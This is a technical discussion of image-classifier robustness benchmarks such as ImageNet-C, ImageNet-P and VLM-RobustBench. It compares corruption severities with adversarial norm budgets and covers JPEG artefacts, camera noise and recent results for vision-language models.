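Zargarbashi and colleagues describe a system that certifies each image it receives, whether or not someone has altered it. Suppose attackers can change an image by at most 0.5 in L2 norm. If the received image has a certified radius above 0.5, the clean original lies within that radius and has the same label, so any attack failed to change the label, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Otherwise, the system abstains.

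Cullen and colleagues concede that the label is stable if the attacker's budget is known and the certificate covers it, though the label may still be wrong. A wrong label is an ordinary accuracy problem, which robustness methods are not designed to solve. The assumption that attackers keep to a budget is a more serious problem. Even the one-pixel shift of a sharp edge has an L2 length of 9.8, three times the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify at σ = 1.

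## What the noise tests in corruption benchmarks measure

A corruption benchmark is a fixed set of altered test images. Papers that report a classifier's robustness to noise often use ImageNet-C or a benchmark modelled on it. These benchmarks grade noise by severity rather than norm, so comparing their results with attack results requires converting one scale into the other.

### How ImageNet-C works

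Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of every image. Four more corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are for developers who want to tune a method without using the main test.

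Hendrycks and Dietterich chose corruptions over norm balls for practical reasons. Many classifiers must process poor-quality images that nobody has tampered with. They also observed that researchers had begun to use "robustness" to mean adversarial robustness alone. In speech recognition, by contrast, researchers paid more attention to street noise and background chatter than to attacks, because such noise is everywhere and still causes errors.

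Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The corruption error of model f on corruption c is

CE = (sum of f's error rates over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the five severities)

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. A ResNet-50 trained only on clean images has an mCE of 76.7%.

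A model can lower its mCE by being more accurate on clean images. A second metric, the relative mCE, therefore compares only how much corruption increases each model's error. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error rises 45 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%, and ResNet-50's rises 47 points, from 23.9% to about 71%. ResNet-50's corruption error for Gaussian noise is 80%, but its relative corruption error is 104%. Averaged over all corruptions, its relative figure is 105%, and Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks.

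### The severities as L2 lengths

The documentation of YAMLE, a machine-learning library, reproduces the benchmark's code with the settings for each severity. For ImageNet-sized images, the standard deviation σ of the Gaussian noise rises from 0.08 to 0.38, and the impulse noise replaces between 3% and 27% of colour values. The photon scale c of the shot noise falls from 60 to 3, which means fewer photons and so more noise.

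The table gives the typical L2 length of each noise, after clipping, on a 224 by 224 colour image (d = 150,528) with pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Severity | Gaussian: σ | L2 length | Shot: c | L2 length | Impulse: share replaced | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 30 | 60 | 33 | 3% | 39 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 43 | 25 | 50 | 6% | 55 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 63 | 12 | 69 | 9% | 67 |
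| 4 | 0.26 | 86 | 5 | 100 | 17% | 92 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 114 | 3 | 123 | 27% | 116 |

At severity 1, impulse noise is about 30% longer than Gaussian noise. At severity 5, the lengths of Gaussian, shot and impulse noise are within 8% of each other, but only because clipping shortens Gaussian and shot noise. Without clipping, their lengths would be 147 and 158, respectively.

Shot noise is again shorter on dark images. On an image with every pixel value at 0.1, its length at severity 1 is 16, compared with 43 for impulse noise. A model that seems to tolerate shot noise better than impulse noise may just have been tested on shorter noise, especially if the test set has many dark photographs.

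The mismatch is larger in CIFAR-10-C. At severity 5, Gaussian and shot noise both have a length of about 5.2, compared with 8.5 for impulse noise. Averaged over the five severities, impulse noise is about two thirds longer than shot noise. This extra length may explain why the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues tested was less accurate under impulse noise (53.3%) than under shot noise (59.3%).

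The same severity level also corresponds to different amounts of noise in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has σ = 0.10, which is between severities 1 and 2 in ImageNet-C.

### Comparison with attack budgets

Common budgets for attacks on ImageNet models are 3 in L2 and 4/255 in L∞, and the sparse attacks described earlier changed up to 50 pixels. Even the mildest benchmark noise greatly exceeds all of these:

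- In L2, Gaussian noise is about 10 times as long as the budget at severity 1 and 38 times as long at severity 5.
- In L∞, Gaussian noise at severity 1 moves about 84% of colour values by more than 4/255. The largest change in an image is typically about 93 intensity steps.
- In L0, impulse noise at severity 1 replaces about 4,500 colour values, which affects roughly 4,400 pixels.

A model can do well under noise with this large an L2 norm and still have adversarial errors close to the image. By the half-space formula, a linear classifier that misclassifies 1% of noise draws at σ = 0.38 has its boundary 0.88 from the image. A model could therefore get 99% of images right under the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C and still have errors at less than a third of the L2 budget of 3. If its boundary were 3 away, the error rate at this σ would be about 10⁻¹⁵, which is too low for any test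 set to measure.

The benchmark also can't show how often noise causes errors on a given image, which the formula requires, because it has only one noisy copy of each image at each severity. Its noise is too strong for ordinary networks as well. ResNet-50's average error is 71%, far above the 50% at which the formula gives a distance of zero from the image to the boundary.

Testers can't make the two kinds of test comparable by raising the attack budget to the length of the noise. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a blank mid-grey picture is 112 away from the original in L2. A ball with a radius of 114, the length of Gaussian noise at severity 5, therefore contains that blank picture, so no classifier could label every point in the ball correctly. Random noise of the same length usually leaves the object recognisable to a person because it doesn't cancel the image.

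### Why blur, fog, contrast and brightness fit no norm

Every corruption changes the image by some distance in every norm, but for corruptions other than noise, that distance is a poor indicator of the harm. The brightness corruption adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to the strongest colour channel of each pixel and scales the other two in proportion. The contrast corruption pulls all values towards the image's average, leaving between 40% and 5% of the original contrast.

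The table compares these two with the three noises. The lengths are averages over the five severities, again assuming evenly spread pixel values. The brightness figure assumes a grey picture and would be up to about 40% lower for strongly coloured ones. The AlexNet error rates come from Hendrycks and Dietterich's appendix, and multiplying them by ResNet-50's corruption errors gives the last column.

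| Corruption | Mean L2 length | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 67 | 88.6% | 71% |
| Shot noise | 75 | 89.4% | 73% |
| Impulse noise | 74 | 92.3% | 77% |
| Contrast | 88 | 85.3% | 61% |
| Brightness | 101 | 56.5% | 32% |

On grey pictures, the brightness change has the largest norm of the five perturbations but does by far the least harm. It raises ResNet-50's error 8 points over its clean-image error, while Gaussian noise, which has a smaller norm, raises it 47 points.

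The difference is due to direction. Brightening shifts an image along a direction that preserves the shapes of objects, and training photographs already vary considerably along it. A random draw from the L2 ball almost never points that way. If the ball has a radius of 101, the draw's typical component along the direction of uniform brightening is only 0.26. Therefore, neither random noise nor an L2 attack at the usual budget tests the effect of a change in lighting.

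Fog mixes the image with a random cloud pattern. If the image's brightest point is white, the image makes up 40% of the mix at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. Severities 3 and 4 mix in the same amount of fog and differ only in how rough the cloud pattern is, which would hardly change the perturbation's norm.

A blur setting doesn't correspond to a typical length, because the size of the change depends on the image. Blurring a clear sky changes almost nothing at any strength. Blurring a fine checkerboard of black and white pixels turns it grey, which changes every value by 0.5 and gives an L2 length of 194. One could measure the average length on a given test set, but it would depend on the photographs as much as on the blur.

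### Small changes and a broken defence

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark with much milder changes. It contains sequences of more than 30 altered versions of each image. In most sequences, each frame slightly alters the previous one, for instance by shifting the picture one pixel sideways, but in noise sequences each frame adds a small amount of new noise to the clean image. The score is the probability that the predicted label changes, so it measures stability rather than correctness.

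AlexNet changed its label on 23.65% of frames with Gaussian noise. ResNet-50's rate was 59% of that, or about 14%.

A defence that attacks have bypassed can still improve a network's results on noise tests, which matters when noise is used to check claimed defences. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar class scores to an image and to an attacked copy of it. Other researchers had already bypassed it with stronger attacks, but a Tiny ImageNet network fine-tuned with this method changed its label 41% less often on ImageNet-P's small images. The improvement covered noise, blur, weather and digital changes.

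The failed defences that Ford and colleagues examined had not improved performance under Gaussian noise. Adversarial logit pairing, however, failed against attacks but still did well in tests with random changes. This doesn't contradict the half-space formula, since the method may have moved the boundary outwards by less than an attacker's budget.

### The effect of saving noise as JPEG

The released ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image in the "Gaussian noise" category contains compression artefacts as well as Gaussian noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention the compression when they describe the dataset. Ford and colleagues found that the artefacts can determine the outcome of the test.

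An Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet with Gaussian noise scored 57% on the strongest Gaussian noise when the noise was added in memory, but 10% on the released, compressed files for the same corruption and severity. In one example, the network was 99% confident that the uncompressed noisy picture showed a space shuttle, but it labelled the compressed version a submarine, although people can hardly see any difference between the two.

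The effect was much larger on the noise-trained network than on an ordinary one. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

| Noise | Training | Noise added in memory | Released JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Ordinary | 40.3 | 36.6 |
| Gaussian | With Gaussian noise | 67.5 | 40.3 |
| Shot | Ordinary | 38.7 | 34.3 |
| Shot | With Gaussian noise | 67.5 | 38.8 |
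| Impulse | Ordinary | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| Impulse | With Gaussian noise | 66.4 | 37.7 |

Noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 27 points when the noise was added in memory, but by less than 4 points when the noisy images were read from JPEG files. Noise training therefore appears to help greatly or hardly at all, depending on which version of the images is used for testing.

A likely cause is that the original noise is independent from pixel to pixel, whereas JPEG encodes the image in small blocks and discards mainly fine detail, so the remaining errors are correlated between neighbouring pixels. The network had learned to ignore only independent noise, which it did very well. It therefore still performed well when the noise changed from Gaussian to impulse, but badly when the noise became correlated. For this network, correlation between neighbouring pixels mattered far more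 than the distribution at each pixel, which is the only property the usual pairing is based on.

Testers can avoid the problem by generating the corruptions themselves. For example, the PyPI package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* corrupts an image held in memory. Published scores from two papers are then comparable only if both used the same method.

The difficulty seems specific to compressed files. CIFAR-10-C and MNIST-C, a version for handwritten digits, store pixel values without JPEG compression. In November 2026 Cohen and Gilmore reported that noise they generated themselves gave the same results as these two releases. Cohen and Gilmore use the same three noise types as ImageNet-C but extend the scale to nine severities, because no existing release covers the whole range from clean images to pure noise.

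### When training resembles the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the benchmark's corruptions, because doing so would lead researchers to overestimate a model's robustness. Most of an improvement in the overall score can come from the noise types alone, as in the training experiments described earlier.

The three noise categories contribute 16.3 of ResNet-50's 76.7 points of mCE. Halving its noise errors alone would lower the mCE to about 68.5%. This is slightly better than the 69.3% the same network reached after additional training on images in altered artistic styles, which was meant to make it rely less on texture. Halving is realistic, at least when noise is applied to images in memory, because noise training cut the Inception network's error under Gaussian noise by almost half in that setting.

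The rules discourage training on Gaussian, shot or impulse noise but explicitly allow uniform noise. The ResNet-18 scores in PRBench suggest that classifiers respond almost identically to dense noises of equal L2 length. A developer who trains on uniform noise of suitable strength can therefore follow the rules and get most of the benefit of training on the test noise.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues trained on Gaussian and speckle noise and easily reached the previous best result on ImageNet-C, which they present as evidence that well-tuned noise training generalises to unseen corruptions. The overall score isn't enough to show this, because the benchmark includes Gaussian noise and shot noise, which is closely related to speckle. One has to look at the 12 non-noise corruptions separately, as Siedel and colleagues did when they reported errors with and without the noise types.

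The problem also affects corruptions other than noise. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that scores depend on how closely the alterations made to training images resemble the test corruptions. A high score may therefore mean that the developer's choice of training images happened to suit the benchmark.

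### How camera noise differs

ImageNet-C adds noise to finished photographs, but most camera noise arises at the sensor, before the camera processes the picture. That processing changes how the noise depends on brightness and on neighbouring pixels.

Sensor noise from photon counting has a standard deviation proportional to √I, where I is the amount of light. But image files store brightness on a curved scale, roughly I^(1/2.2). A small error in I becomes an error in the stored value after multiplication by the slope of this curve, which is proportional to I^(1/2.2 − 1). The standard deviation of the stored value is therefore proportional to

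I^(1/2) · I^(1/2.2 − 1) ≈ I^(−0.05)

Over a hundredfold range of light, the standard deviation of photon noise in a stored photograph varies by only about a quarter. The benchmark generates shot noise as if the stored value were the amount of light, so the standard deviation of its shot noise nearly triples over the same range. Before any further processing, photon noise in a stored photograph would therefore look more like the benchmark's Gaussian noise than its shot noise, even though shot noise has the better physical justification.

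Most sensors record only one colour at each position, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring positions, which spreads each error over several pixels. The camera then usually smooths and compresses the image, leaving noise that is weaker than at the sensor and correlated between neighbouring pixels. All three noise types in ImageNet-C are independent from pixel to pixel before JPEG compression. The noise-trained network's collapse on compressed files suggests that engineers should not infer a camera's failure rate from such a benchmark without testing on the camera's own output.

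### Vision-language models in 2026

Recent corruption tests often examine vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so its results don't cover the strongest proprietary systems. It applied 49 kinds of alteration, most at three levels, to the images in MMBench, a question set that mainly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which tests expert knowledge and reasoning.

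On MMBench, the models answered between 85% and 91% of the questions correctly with clean images. Shot noise was the most damaging noise, and these are the resulting losses of accuracy in percentage points:

| Model or family | Low (c = 25) | Mid (c = 10) | High (c = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, average of three models | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| InternVL3.5, average of three models | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
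| Gemma 3, 12B | 2.5 | 8.4 | 12.9 |
| Molmo2, average of two models | – | – | 5.6 |

On MMBench, neither Gaussian nor salt-and-pepper noise was among the five most harmful alterations for any of the nine models in the main comparison, at any level. Gaussian noise at the low level (σ = 0.02) raised MMBench accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on average. The few published figures for salt-and-pepper noise come from MMMU-Pro, where it was among the five most harmful alterations in two cases. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 2.2 points at the high level (noise on 8% of pixels), and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points at the low level (1% of pixels).

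These results don't show that the models are especially sensitive to shot noise. The next table gives the typical change per colour value (the L2 length divided by √d), which can be compared across image sizes. The calculation again assumes evenly spread values, and it also assumes that the shot-noise scale means the same as in ImageNet-C.

| Level | Gaussian | Salt-and-pepper | Shot |
|---|---|---|---|
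| Low | 0.020 | 0.058 | 0.128 |
| Mid | 0.058 | 0.115 | 0.192 |
| High | 0.095 | 0.163 | 0.257 |

The weakest shot noise has a larger norm than the strongest Gaussian noise. At the low level, the norm of shot noise is more than six times that of Gaussian noise. The ranking of the noise types may therefore reflect only the choice of settings.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models often handle strong noise and compression well but are fragile when the spatial structure of an image changes. Their strong Gaussian noise has σ = 0.10, which is below severity 2 of ImageNet-C. The test gives little evidence of how these models would perform at σ = 0.38, and even less at σ = 3, which *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* includes.

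The evidence for spatial fragility is more convincing. Resampling the image at the high level lowered every model's MMBench score by at least 26 points, and Molmo2-8B's by 33.9. Mild glass blur, which shuffles pixels locally, lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, and turning the image upside down lowered them by 10.3.

Brightness again caused little harm relative to its norm. The high level darkens the image to a tenth of its original values, a typical change of 0.52 per colour value and twice the norm of the strongest shot noise. The three Qwen3-VL models lost an average of 4.0 points from this darkening and 5.1 from the shot noise. Saxena and colleagues also report an average loss of 1.6 points for nine models under the same darkening. This is hard to reconcile with the Qwen3-VL figure, but both losses are small for such a large change.

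Differences of about one percentage point mean little in these results. The MMBench sample has 869 questions and the MMMU-Pro sample has 532. At the low level on MMBench, about 1.8% of answers changed from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right, so chance could shift the measured loss by about a point in either direction. Fixed random seeds make a result repeatable, but they don't rule out sampling variance, as Saxena and colleagues claim they do, because another noise draw or another sample of questions could still give a different result.

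The effect of noise also depends on the task. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are more vulnerable to disturbed visual features when they have to distinguish similar categories, such as bird species, than in general tasks. For example, a model may still detect a bird in a noisy image but fail to identify its species.

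### Noise and attacks on the same models

VLM-RobustBench includes no norm-bounded attacks. Saxena and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as a separate, complementary subject.

*Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, September 2026) applies both common corruptions and an L∞ attack to vision-language models and measures the models' internal activity. In ten of the 25 models, processing an image can produce a "spike", an internal value at least a thousand times the typical size. Six common corruptions often created spikes or moved them to another part of the image, and less often removed them.

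The attack searched for a small change that would create or remove a spike. A budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual L∞ budget for ImageNet, was enough in nine of the ten models. In one example, the attack raised the largest value in InternVL3.5-14B from 204 times the typical size to 19,628 times, and the model still recognised the cheese in the picture.

Across the models, yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93% to 100% of the attack attempts. The attack was not designed to change the answers, so this stability isn't evidence of adversarial robustness. An attack that targets the answer directly might succeed with the same budget. The results from Ngnawé and colleagues show that random corruptions and a tiny worst-case change can disturb the same internal mechanism, but they don't include a noise error rate or an adversarial distance for the models' answers.
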